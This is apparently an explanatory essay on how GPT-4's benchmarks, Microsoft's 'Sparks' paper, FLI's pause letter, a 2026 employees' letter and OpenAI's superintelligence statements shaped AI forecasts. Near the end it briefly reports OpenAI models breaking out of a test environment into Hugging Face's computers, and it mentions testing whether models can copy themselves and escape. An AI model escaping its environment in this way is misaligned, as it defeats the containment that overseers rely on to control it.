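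The same table contained some poor results. In English literature, GPT-4 placed between the 8th and 22nd percentiles, no better than GPT-3.5. It solved 3 of 45 hard programming problems. On one school mathematics competition it scored 30 out of 150, less than a candidate gets for leaving every answer blank. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-3.5's answers to GPT-4's about 30% of the time.

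Some of the exam questions were in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result. It also left BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, out of its reported results because parts of it had accidentally got into the training data.

One finding mattered more for timelines than any exam. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted how well it would predict text, using the formula

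L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here C is the computing power used in training and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards a minimum, c, as computing power grows. OpenAI fitted the formula to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and accurately predicted GPT-4's loss. A company that can do this can estimate how much lower a larger model's loss will be before paying to train it. But the formula does not show which abilities come with a lower loss, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of them remained hard to predict.

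### The bar exam, re-estimated

GPT-4's bar exam result became its best known, but the reported percentile was too high. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI did not document its source. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a probable explanation in a footnote by the researchers who ran the test, which mentioned an online percentile chart. A chart from Illinois for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and the median score in Illinois was about 264 in February, compared with 282 in July.

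Martínez kept GPT-4's score of 298 and compared it with the scores of other groups. For first-time candidates and for those who passed, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, estimated its centre and spread from official data, and calculated what share of people scored below GPT-4.

| Comparison group | Overall | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
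| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract gives the last overall figure as 48th, not 45th. Martínez also reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the testers had graded the essays, so even 298 may be too high.

The original testers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, but other researchers have accepted it. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), which trained smaller models on bar exam questions, used Martínez's figures to describe GPT-4's performance. Martínez's figures are more convincing than OpenAI's, because a comparison with people who had mostly failed the exam on their previous attempt is little guide to how a model compares with lawyers.

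The correction changes GPT-4's rank much more than it changes the improvement over GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's score of 213 fails everywhere and GPT-4's 298 passes everywhere, regardless of which candidates they are compared with. People who had shortened their timelines because models went from failing to passing in a few months therefore had no reason to lengthen them again, unlike those who had shortened them because they thought GPT-4 was better than nine lawyers in ten.

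### The "Sparks" paper

On 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper on the model. It argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, still incomplete version of AGI, and that its performance was "strikingly close to human-level". Fox Business put that phrase at the top of its story, *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*.

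The researchers had used GPT-4 for about six months while Microsoft was building it into its search engine, according to BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). Their version handled only text, and OpenAI had not yet trained it to avoid harmful answers. Because they had signed confidentiality agreements, a small group met every Friday to compare notes with the few colleagues they could talk to.

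"Sparks of AGI" took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 researchers signed in 1994 and a journal reprinted as an editorial in 1997. The statement describes intelligence as a general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. The paper used "AGI" to mean a system with these abilities at or above human level. The critics Emily Bender and Alex Hanna directed listeners to the editorial in the notes to their podcast episode *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023). The editorial also makes contested claims about race and IQ, which made it a poor authority, though they have no bearing on whether GPT-4 fits the definition.

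In an interview recorded that month for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck said the team had not relied on standard benchmarks because they were too easy for GPT-4, which might also have seen the answers in training. The team instead made up tasks that it thought could not be online.

In one test from the "Sparks of AGI" paper, researchers asked GPT-4 to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. ChatGPT had suggested balancing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 laid the book flat, arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and put the laptop on the eggs, then the bottle, then the nail. *This American Life* broadcast both answers in its episode "Greetings, People Of Earth".

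In another test, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for technical diagrams. It wrote code that drew a crude animal made of ovals and rectangles, with a small yellow triangle for a horn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected it had memorised a drawing. The team deleted the code for the horn, turned the animal round and asked GPT-4 in a new session to put the horn back. It put the horn on the head. This is fairly strong evidence against simple copying, because a memorised drawing would not show where the horn belongs on an altered version.

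The third test covered theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe. In the puzzle, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-4 answered that John would look in the basket and Mark in the box, and added that the box and the basket would think nothing because they are not sentient. This was weaker evidence than the unicorn, because psychologists have used versions of the puzzle since the 1980s and the training data surely contained many of them.

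### The failures the team reported

The team also described what GPT-4 could not do. One example was a problem that required changing one number on the left side of 9 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 72 to make the total 99. A person can try each number in turn and find that replacing 4 with 7 works. Bubeck said that GPT-4 guessed on problems like this and, after writing down a wrong answer, went on to justify it. It also made mistakes in simple addition and invented facts, such as the wrong gate for the McDonald's at Seattle's airport. It retained nothing from one session to the next and could not easily learn new concepts.

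The definition of AGI that the paper adopted included both planning and learning from experience. By that standard GPT-4 was not AGI, and "incomplete" was a major qualification. Bubeck acknowledged this when he told his interviewer that he meant AGI in lower-case letters.

The paper had a bolder working title, "First Contact With an AGI System", which readers found in the source file, where the team had disabled but not deleted it. Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, told the *New York Times* that they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour. They settled on "Sparks" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

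### Objections and replies

Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI had that version of the model. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful, and Bubeck told an audience at MIT that the unicorns got worse once OpenAI trained the model for safety. If the public version failed a test, the researchers could blame the difference between versions. Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science" and argued that nobody could test its main claim without knowing what was in the training data. Bubeck acknowledged that the Microsoft team did not know either. The team replied that it had invented new tasks and altered them, which weakens the objection for the unicorn but much less for the cat.

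Other critics objected to how the team chose its examples. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist whose comments to *Wired* appear in the University of Illinois' *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), thought that the paper showed interesting phenomena and then made "really over-the-top claims". Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that the team admits in the introduction to a subjective and informal approach. A reader cannot work out the success rate from a dozen successes. In 50 attempts, a model that succeeds 30% of the time produces 15 good examples and one that succeeds 90% of the time produces 45, and either is enough to fill a chapter. Kamar herself told the *Times* that the behaviours were "not always consistent". The published failures show that the team was not hiding bad results, but they do not establish how often the model succeeds.

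Bubeck sometimes claimed more than the evidence supported. He called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding", partly because it had beaten every human user of a website that offers mock job interviews. OpenAI's table, published the same month, put it below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. But he also said it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire GPT-4 as an engineer, because interviews designed for people don't test whether a candidate can remember the previous day.

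The third objection was that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was selling products built on GPT-4. The company stood to gain from the paper whether or not it was right, so its praise is little evidence of the paper's accuracy. The researchers had more to lose, since claiming AGI can ruin a computer scientist's reputation, but Microsoft also reorganised parts of its laboratories around the subject and gave Bubeck a group to run. Lee and another author, Ronen Eldan, said they had been sceptical before using the model, and Lee had worried that Microsoft was spending too much on it. They were probably sincere, so the paper is good evidence that GPT-4 astonished experts who used it for months, but weaker evidence that it was nearly AGI.

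The paper reached the general public mostly in May, after the *Times* story. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) then reported that, according to Microsoft, GPT-4 was several levels more advanced than anyone had thought. Forecasts on Metaculus had already shifted in March, but the paper came out just after GPT-4 and on the same day as the open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models, so the timing alone cannot show what caused the shift.

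### What held up in later models

Most of the successes reflected real abilities rather than quirks of one private version. Public models later wrote code that produced far better drawings. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with about 1,900 people on a set of theory-of-mind tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people at tracking false beliefs but did badly at noticing when somebody had said something tactless. Bubeck had also been struck that GPT-4 could use a search engine, or even an invented software tool, from a plain description. This turned out to be one of the team's most important observations, because AI agents depend on that ability.

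Several of the failures proved temporary, and Bubeck correctly predicted how one of them would be fixed. He thought that predicting the next word might be good enough for training, but that a model would need "a slightly different system" when answering, so that it could plan and go back over its mistakes. OpenAI's o1 did roughly that in 2024. He was too optimistic about the facts that models invent when summarising a text. He expected that this problem could soon be "fully solved", but models were still doing it years later.

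Bubeck also thought that proving a theorem no human could prove would leave no room for doubt. GPT-4 could not do this. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Altman told an audience at Stanford that a later OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that had long stumped people. That supports Bubeck's guess that such a feat was plausible, but it does not show that GPT-4 was an early AGI, since the systems that do new mathematics have what he said GPT-4 lacked.

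### "The end of the era" of giant models

In April 2023, three weeks after the paper appeared, Altman told an audience at MIT that the era of giant models was ending, as Meyer reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (2023). He said that OpenAI would make its models better in other ways, and that it was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

Altman was talking about parameters. As Meyer noted, he wanted people to focus on "rapidly increasing capability", and he was happy for that to come from smaller models or from several working together. The Decoder reported his comparison with the chip industry, which once competed on clock speed and later made much faster chips without raising it. To a reader who had seen the charts in January, though, his remarks sounded like a slowdown, and Futurism reported them as a warning that the age of simply scaling up AI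 might already be over.

The remark was also easy for Altman to make. GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million to train, which gave him a financial reason to prefer other methods, and an open letter had just asked OpenAI to stop building larger models. The remark was still a fairly good technical forecast. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of early 2025, was expensive and only modestly better, and the company withdrew it from its service for developers within months, while o1 and its successors improved quickly by reasoning for longer. Altman continued to believe in scaling in the broader sense of using more computing power and data. The Decoder reported that in a later talk at Stanford he called betting against it "quite misguided". His April 2023 remark was a reason to expect slower progress only if progress meant adding parameters.

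## The open letter calling for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from technology, published the letter asking OpenAI to stop building larger models. FLI staff wrote the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and tens of thousands of people signed it. Critics accused FLI of exaggerating what AI could do, and so of spreading the belief that made the letter alarming.

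### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research and products already on the market would not be affected. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated material, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

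It was unclear which models the pause would cover. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it. But OpenAI had just refused to disclose that figure for GPT-4, so its rivals could not know exactly what the limit was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, thought that at most four organisations could train a model more powerful than GPT-4 within six months. He expected a pause to have little effect on progress and valued it mainly as practice in cooperation.

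FLI wrote that existing systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It raised its fears about future systems by asking whether people should automate away all the jobs, risk losing control of civilisation, or develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It gave no dates or probabilities for these outcomes. Questions like these, like Altman's "could" in December 2022, can make an event sound likely without committing anyone to a forecast.

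FLI based its claim about existing systems on OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Microsoft's "Sparks" paper. Both came from companies that were selling GPT-4, and both described failures that FLI left out. FLI also cited OpenAI's February statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power. FLI agreed and added, "That point is now."

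### Dates, signatures and forgeries

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but FLI published it about a week later, after spending weeks collecting signatures in private. FLI had asked recipients to keep the text confidential, but someone shared it on social media too early. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* gives the publication day as Tuesday (28 March), while the *New York Times*, quoted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, gives Wednesday. Time zones may explain the difference. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted the text to an online forum at 04:04 on 29 March, which was still Tuesday evening in California if the forum used universal time.

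Few people had seen the letter by 23 March, so a forecast that changed that day could not have been a response to it. Forecasts of AGI were already moving that month, which makes the letter's effect harder to measure.

Besides Bengio and Russell, the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Fortune also named the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed, but nobody from OpenAI did.

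Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, briefly appeared to have signed the letter. Brandon Gorrell, writing in the newsletter Pirate Wires, saw Altman's and Bill Gates's names at the top of the list before the official release. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's vice-president, told him that both signatures were fake and that FLI had tightened its checks. Altman's name then appeared again, followed by the rapper Ja Rule's. Other pranksters signed as Xi Jinping and as Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter. The false Altman signature was the most misleading, because a call from him to stop his own company's work would have been credible evidence of concern, since it went against the company's interests.

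Published counts of the signatures differ widely. Fortune reported more than 1,100 on 29 March, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800 two days later. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) put the number at over 50,000 within two months. Yet *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) gave "more than 30,000" a year later, and FLI's website showed 31,810 in 2026.

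The figures most likely differ because of a backlog in checking signatures. According to a notice that Gorrell copied from the site, FLI was still collecting signatures but had stopped displaying new ones so that its staff could catch up. If so, about 50,000 people filled in the form and about 32,000 names passed the checks. A later FLI letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence also had over 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. Later writers could confuse the two letters, but that would not explain a figure published in 2023.

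### The researchers FLI cited

The first footnote in FLI's letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague. The footnote supported the statement that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". Gebru objected in Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* that the paper had argued nearly the opposite. One of its main points was that people do harm by claiming that language models have such intelligence.

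Bender called the letter "dripping" with hype. She wrote that she and her colleagues had warned of the concentration of power in a few hands, the reproduction of systems of oppression, and damage to the natural environment and to the supply of reliable information, none of which depended on AI becoming too powerful. Mitchell told Reuters that FLI had treated questionable ideas as given, and that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported on a joint reply that Bender, Mitchell and their co-authors published on 31 March. They supported some of FLI's proposals, such as watermarking, but thought that talk of imaginary "digital minds" overshadowed them.

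Max Tegmark, FLI's president, answered that citing researchers means only that they endorse the sentence in question, not the whole letter. Gebru had rejected that very sentence, so his reply, though a fair account of how citations work, did not answer her objection. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher FLI had cited, made a similar complaint. Her work concerned how existing AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to do so. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was also cited and stood by the letter, arguing that it was sensible to prepare for events that seem unlikely but would be devastating.

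In an essay published the day after the letter appeared, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argued that each of FLI's questions presented a speculative danger and ignored a related problem that was already hurting people. FLI worried about floods of propaganda, for instance, while Narayanan and Kapoor worried about people relying on chatbots that make mistakes. Narayanan accepted that some of the long-term concerns were valid, but he wrote in a tweet quoted by VentureBeat that the letter "further fuels AI hype" and would probably benefit the companies it was meant to restrain. He also expected it to make companies keep their models from outside researchers. This was at most partly right, since Meta let anyone download its Llama 2 models that July.

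Some other objections were weaker. Bender denied that language models were black boxes, and argued that people could understand them if companies disclosed their training data and design. Disclosure would have helped, but the companies had that information and still could not explain much of what their models did. According to Struckman and Kupiec, Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author on "Sparks", whether GPT-4 had developed its own goals, and Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, complained that the letter contained no actual proposals, but it made at least seven.

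### Was the letter criti-hype?

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for warnings that take promoters' inflated claims as true. A familiar example is the warning that social media companies can control what their users think, which is roughly what those companies tell advertisers.

FLI's letter fits this description in one respect, because it took its evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive" from OpenAI and Microsoft and used it to frighten people rather than to sell them something. The claim was also somewhat inflated for March 2023, given the failures both companies had reported.

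The charge is less convincing for the fears about future systems, because FLI claimed only that these fears might come true. The critics thought them too remote to deserve attention in 2023, but that was partly a disagreement about priorities. Gary Marcus signed the letter even though he believed language models were "shallow, and not close to AGI", because he thought they could still do real damage.

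FLI answered the accusation in its FAQ. It argued that no natural law prevents AI from matching the best humans at almost any task, that many leading scientists thought this achievable, and that several companies had made it their goal. FLI therefore assumed that AGI was possible and would come sooner than many had expected, though it conceded that it might be wrong. This is a reasonable case for taking precautions but weaker evidence about timing, because a company's goal does not show how soon it will succeed. FLI also said that it cared about discrimination, misinformation and other present harms, and that people could work on both kinds of problem.

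Critics also pointed out that Musk was a major donor to FLI. PC Gamer reported that his foundation had given about €3.5 million in 2021. Tegmark found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down the competition, and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. But whatever Musk believed, signing committed him to nothing and did not stop him from building his new company, xAI.

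### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign because he thought FLI was asking for too little. In *Time* on 29 March, he called the pause better than nothing and praised the people who had signed. But he expected that building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He argued that getting from the first ideas about AI to GPT-4 had taken more than sixty years, and that learning to make a superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, which governments would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary.

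The FLI letter was much milder than the most alarming warnings of that week, such as Yudkowsky's article. FLI may have combined the danger of superhuman machines with propaganda and lost jobs because those two dangers worried many more people. Mowshowitz regretted that the letter combined these problems, because they need different solutions, but he thought FLI had done so deliberately. A pause in training could be a first step towards dealing with any of them.

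### Why people signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They wrote to the first hundred whose email addresses were public, and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. Of the 143 people they contacted, 37 contributed, 21 in interviews and the rest in writing.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. Most also did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. James Koppel, a software researcher, was among the exceptions, and thought that even a 1% chance of human extinction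 was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

Most signatories thought AI companies were moving too fast and signed to get the attention of regulators and the public. Some hoped to give the companies an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, believed that companies had slowed down because of the letter, though he admitted that nobody could know.

The signatories' worries included fraud, misinformation, unemployment, weapons and the concentration of power, and the letter's critics shared many of them. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics who signed the letter, was angry about the treatment of badly paid content moderators in Kenya. Gebru, who had much the same concern, had attacked the letter for overlooking the exploitation of African workers.

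Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their study has limitations. A quarter of the people they contacted took part, and those with unusual reasons may have been more willing to explain them. The interviews took place in the weeks after the letter was ridiculed, which gave signatories a motive to distance themselves from its stronger claims. Even so, their admissions are probably true because they are so unflattering.

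### How a joint text exaggerates agreement

Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, told the students that nobody agrees with everything in such a document. He had weighed up the letter and found that it matched his views on average. If most people sign on that basis, a letter can appear to show far more agreement than there is.

Suppose a letter makes three claims: AI is already doing harm, companies are moving too fast, and future AI may escape human control. Of 300 people, 100 believe only the first and second claims, 100 only the second and third, and 100 only the first and third. All 300 sign because agreeing with two claims is enough for them, although each claim has only 200 supporters and nobody believes all three. A reader who assumes that every signatory fears losing control of AI is wrong about 100 of them.

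Readers also cannot tell how many people refused to sign. FLI wrote to hundreds of experts before publication, and 300 signatures from 400 invitations would be much stronger evidence of expert support than 300 from 3,000.

In a comment on Mowshowitz's article, one person who had helped to promote the letter hoped it would make it common knowledge that many people were afraid of whatever came after GPT-4. Readers may well have drawn that conclusion, but if the students' sample is at all typical, many of the experts had signed for other reasons.

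### What happened to public opinion

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, came closest to running an experiment on the effect of these warnings. In April 2023 it recruited 350 American adults online and divided them into seven groups of 50. Each group saw one news item about the dangers of AI, and two of the items argued directly for the six-month pause. Before and after seeing their item, participants named three events that could cause human extinction within a century, estimated the likelihood that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

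| News item | Average rise in estimated chance of extinction | Average rise in concern |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, Yudkowsky's call to shut AI down | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on the pause | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on the pause | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *The Economist*, on AI going rogue | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video, the White House on AI | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| *Time*, Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | about 4 points | 1.3 |
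| Fox News article, an AI "godfather" on extinction | about 4 points | 0.9 |

Every item made its readers or viewers more worried on average. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets were more persuasive, since *The Economist* raised awareness of AI as a cause of extinction in 52% of its group, compared with about 30% for Fox News. But each group had only 50 people, so the difference between *The Economist* and CNN, at 48%, was two people. Barten, who runs the Observatory, wrote one of the articles tested, and it was among the least effective.

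A more serious problem is the lack of a control group that answered the questions twice without seeing a warning about AI. People who have just watched a warning can guess what the researchers hope to find, and some will answer accordingly. The Observatory also asked the second set of questions immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week. It asked about extinction rather than when superintelligence would arrive, and people can become more afraid of superintelligence without expecting it sooner.

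The answers that participants gave before seeing anything may be more informative. In the Observatory's December 2022 survey, 6.9% named AI as a possible cause of extinction without prompting. By April the figure was 12.3%, an increase of 78%, which the Observatory misreported as 178%. ChatGPT spread, OpenAI released GPT-4 and the letter appeared between the two surveys, so the letter can explain at most part of the increase. The Observatory attributed the increase to coverage of ChatGPT, which at least 80% of each group had heard of.

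Opinion polls found majorities in favour of a pause. The pollster YouGov put support in April 2023 at about 60%, varying slightly with the wording. The research organisation Rethink Priorities told its respondents that experts disagreed, and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Support for a pause is poor evidence that people expected superintelligence soon, since many want to slow down a technology because they dislike it or are worried about jobs.

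### What the laboratories did

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also denied an early version's claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5. OpenAI was therefore already refraining, for its own reasons, from the step FLI most feared.

Google told developers in May that it was training Gemini, which it later described as better than GPT-4 on most tests. None of OpenAI's rivals released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 within six months of the letter, but that was because such models took a long time to build. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre complained that companies had put vast sums into the infrastructure for even larger systems.

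The letter probably had more influence on politics. According to FLI's FAQ, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, used the letter within days to urge governments to adopt rules on AI ethics. In May, many of its signatories signed a much shorter statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did the heads of the leading laboratories.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

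Three years later, the laboratories' own staff warned in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

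The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day of its release, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The count rose to 1,324 in a later version that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff.

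These signatories knew more than most of the 2023 signatories because they worked with unreleased systems every day. They also had a recent example. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described how OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment that month and into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. FLI's claim that developers could not reliably control their systems had much better support in 2026 than when GPT-4 was new.

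Vinsel's suspicion still applies to them, since a warning that a company's AI may soon do its own research is also good advertising for the company. The letter was also easy to sign, because it committed the companies to nothing. But 267 people signed anonymously, which suggests that some employees saw a personal risk in signing.

Like FLI's letter, this one drew signatories with a wide range of opinions. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be necessary. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google feared slowing AI down could do more harm than good.

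The 2026 text was milder than the views of many who signed it, whereas many signatories of FLI's letter had been less alarmed than its wording suggested. Mowshowitz thought the 2026 text was deliberately and wisely vague, because this allowed more people to sign. Nate Soares, who also signed the 2023 letter and works with Yudkowsky, objected to phrases such as "address emerging risks". He suspected the public would take this to mean fixing the faults of current models, while some signatories meant preventing machines from replacing humanity.

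News coverage made the request sound stronger than it was. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a later pause rather than a pause now.

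## Company statements on superintelligence and the extinction warning

FLI wrote "That point is now" in reply to an essay Altman had published a month earlier. The essay was the first of three texts about superhuman AI that OpenAI posted on its website in 2023. Between the second and the third, the heads of the leading laboratories signed a statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk. Executives rarely warn that their own product could kill everyone, and people disagreed about why these executives did.

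### OpenAI's three texts

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February, Altman used "AGI" to mean AI that is "generally smarter than humans". He gave no date, writing that AGI could come soon or far in the future and that "our current progress could hit a wall". Most of the essay describes how OpenAI planned to act in the meantime. It would release stronger models gradually so that people could adapt, and become more cautious as AGI approached. Altman's only argument about speed was that progress might continue at the rate of the past decade, and that an AGI able to speed up its own development could change the world "surprisingly quickly". He also admitted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

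In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared Altman's essay to an imaginary statement by an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. He thought the essay was very good in the same way. OpenAI had not apologised for its past conduct or offered to change its current conduct, and its promises would take effect only at an indefinite time of its own choosing.

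Altman wrote the second text, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), with Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations, but they gave no evidence for the ten-year timeframe. They defined superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The ten-year claim was arguably about AGI instead, since AI that outperforms experts in most fields is close to what many people mean by that term.

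Media coverage lost that distinction. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI 'superintelligence' is impossible to stop* treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing and reported that people might be close to achieving it. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge subtitled its article *Superintelligence* (2023) "OpenAI Says We Have 10 Years to Prepare", which presented a possibility as a deadline. The article also noted that OpenAI's blog had mentioned superintelligence only twice in eight years, both times in 2023. OpenAI's use of the word made news even though the company presented no new result with it.

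Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, wrote the third text, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), to announce a team that would work out how to control superintelligence. They conceded that superintelligence "seems far off now" but believed it "could arrive this decade". The South China Morning Post reported this as a prediction, but a footnote suggests they were preparing for a possibility. They were very uncertain how fast the technology would develop, and chose to prepare for superintelligence because it was the harder case.

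The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. It planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Sutskever and Leike did offer some evidence here, though only in general terms. They said that several ideas had shown promise in preliminary experiments and that researchers could test many of them on existing models.

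| Text | Claim | Date implied | Hedge | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | AGI will bring great benefits and risks | None | Progress "could hit a wall" | None needed |
| May | AI exceeds experts in most fields | May 2033 | "Conceivable" | None |
| July | Superintelligence arrives | End of the decade | "Could" | None |
| July | Researchers learn how to control it | July 2027 | "Not guaranteed to succeed" | Early experiments |

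The first of the three texts gave no date for superintelligence, the second gave a horizon of ten years, and the third gave one of about seven. OpenAI released no stronger model between May and July that could explain the shorter horizon. It may have seen something in private, but the words "conceivable" and "could" are so loose that its leaders may not have changed their minds.

### Altman at the Senate

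Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, six days before the second text. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old sentence in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus, another witness, then said that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman replied that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, but he signed a statement about it two weeks later.

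He was just as vague about timing. He told one senator that AGI "may take a long time, I'm not sure". Near the end of the hearing, he said more capable systems, which would bring new dangers, were perhaps "not super far" away. Marcus thought AGI was not close "despite all of the media hype" and mentioned 50 years as a possible figure. Neither man gave the senators a reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

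Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. He also asked for safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape, with independent experts checking the results. He rejected FLI's six-month pause, arguing that safety standards mattered more than a fixed delay. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

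### "Wildly overhyped in the short term"

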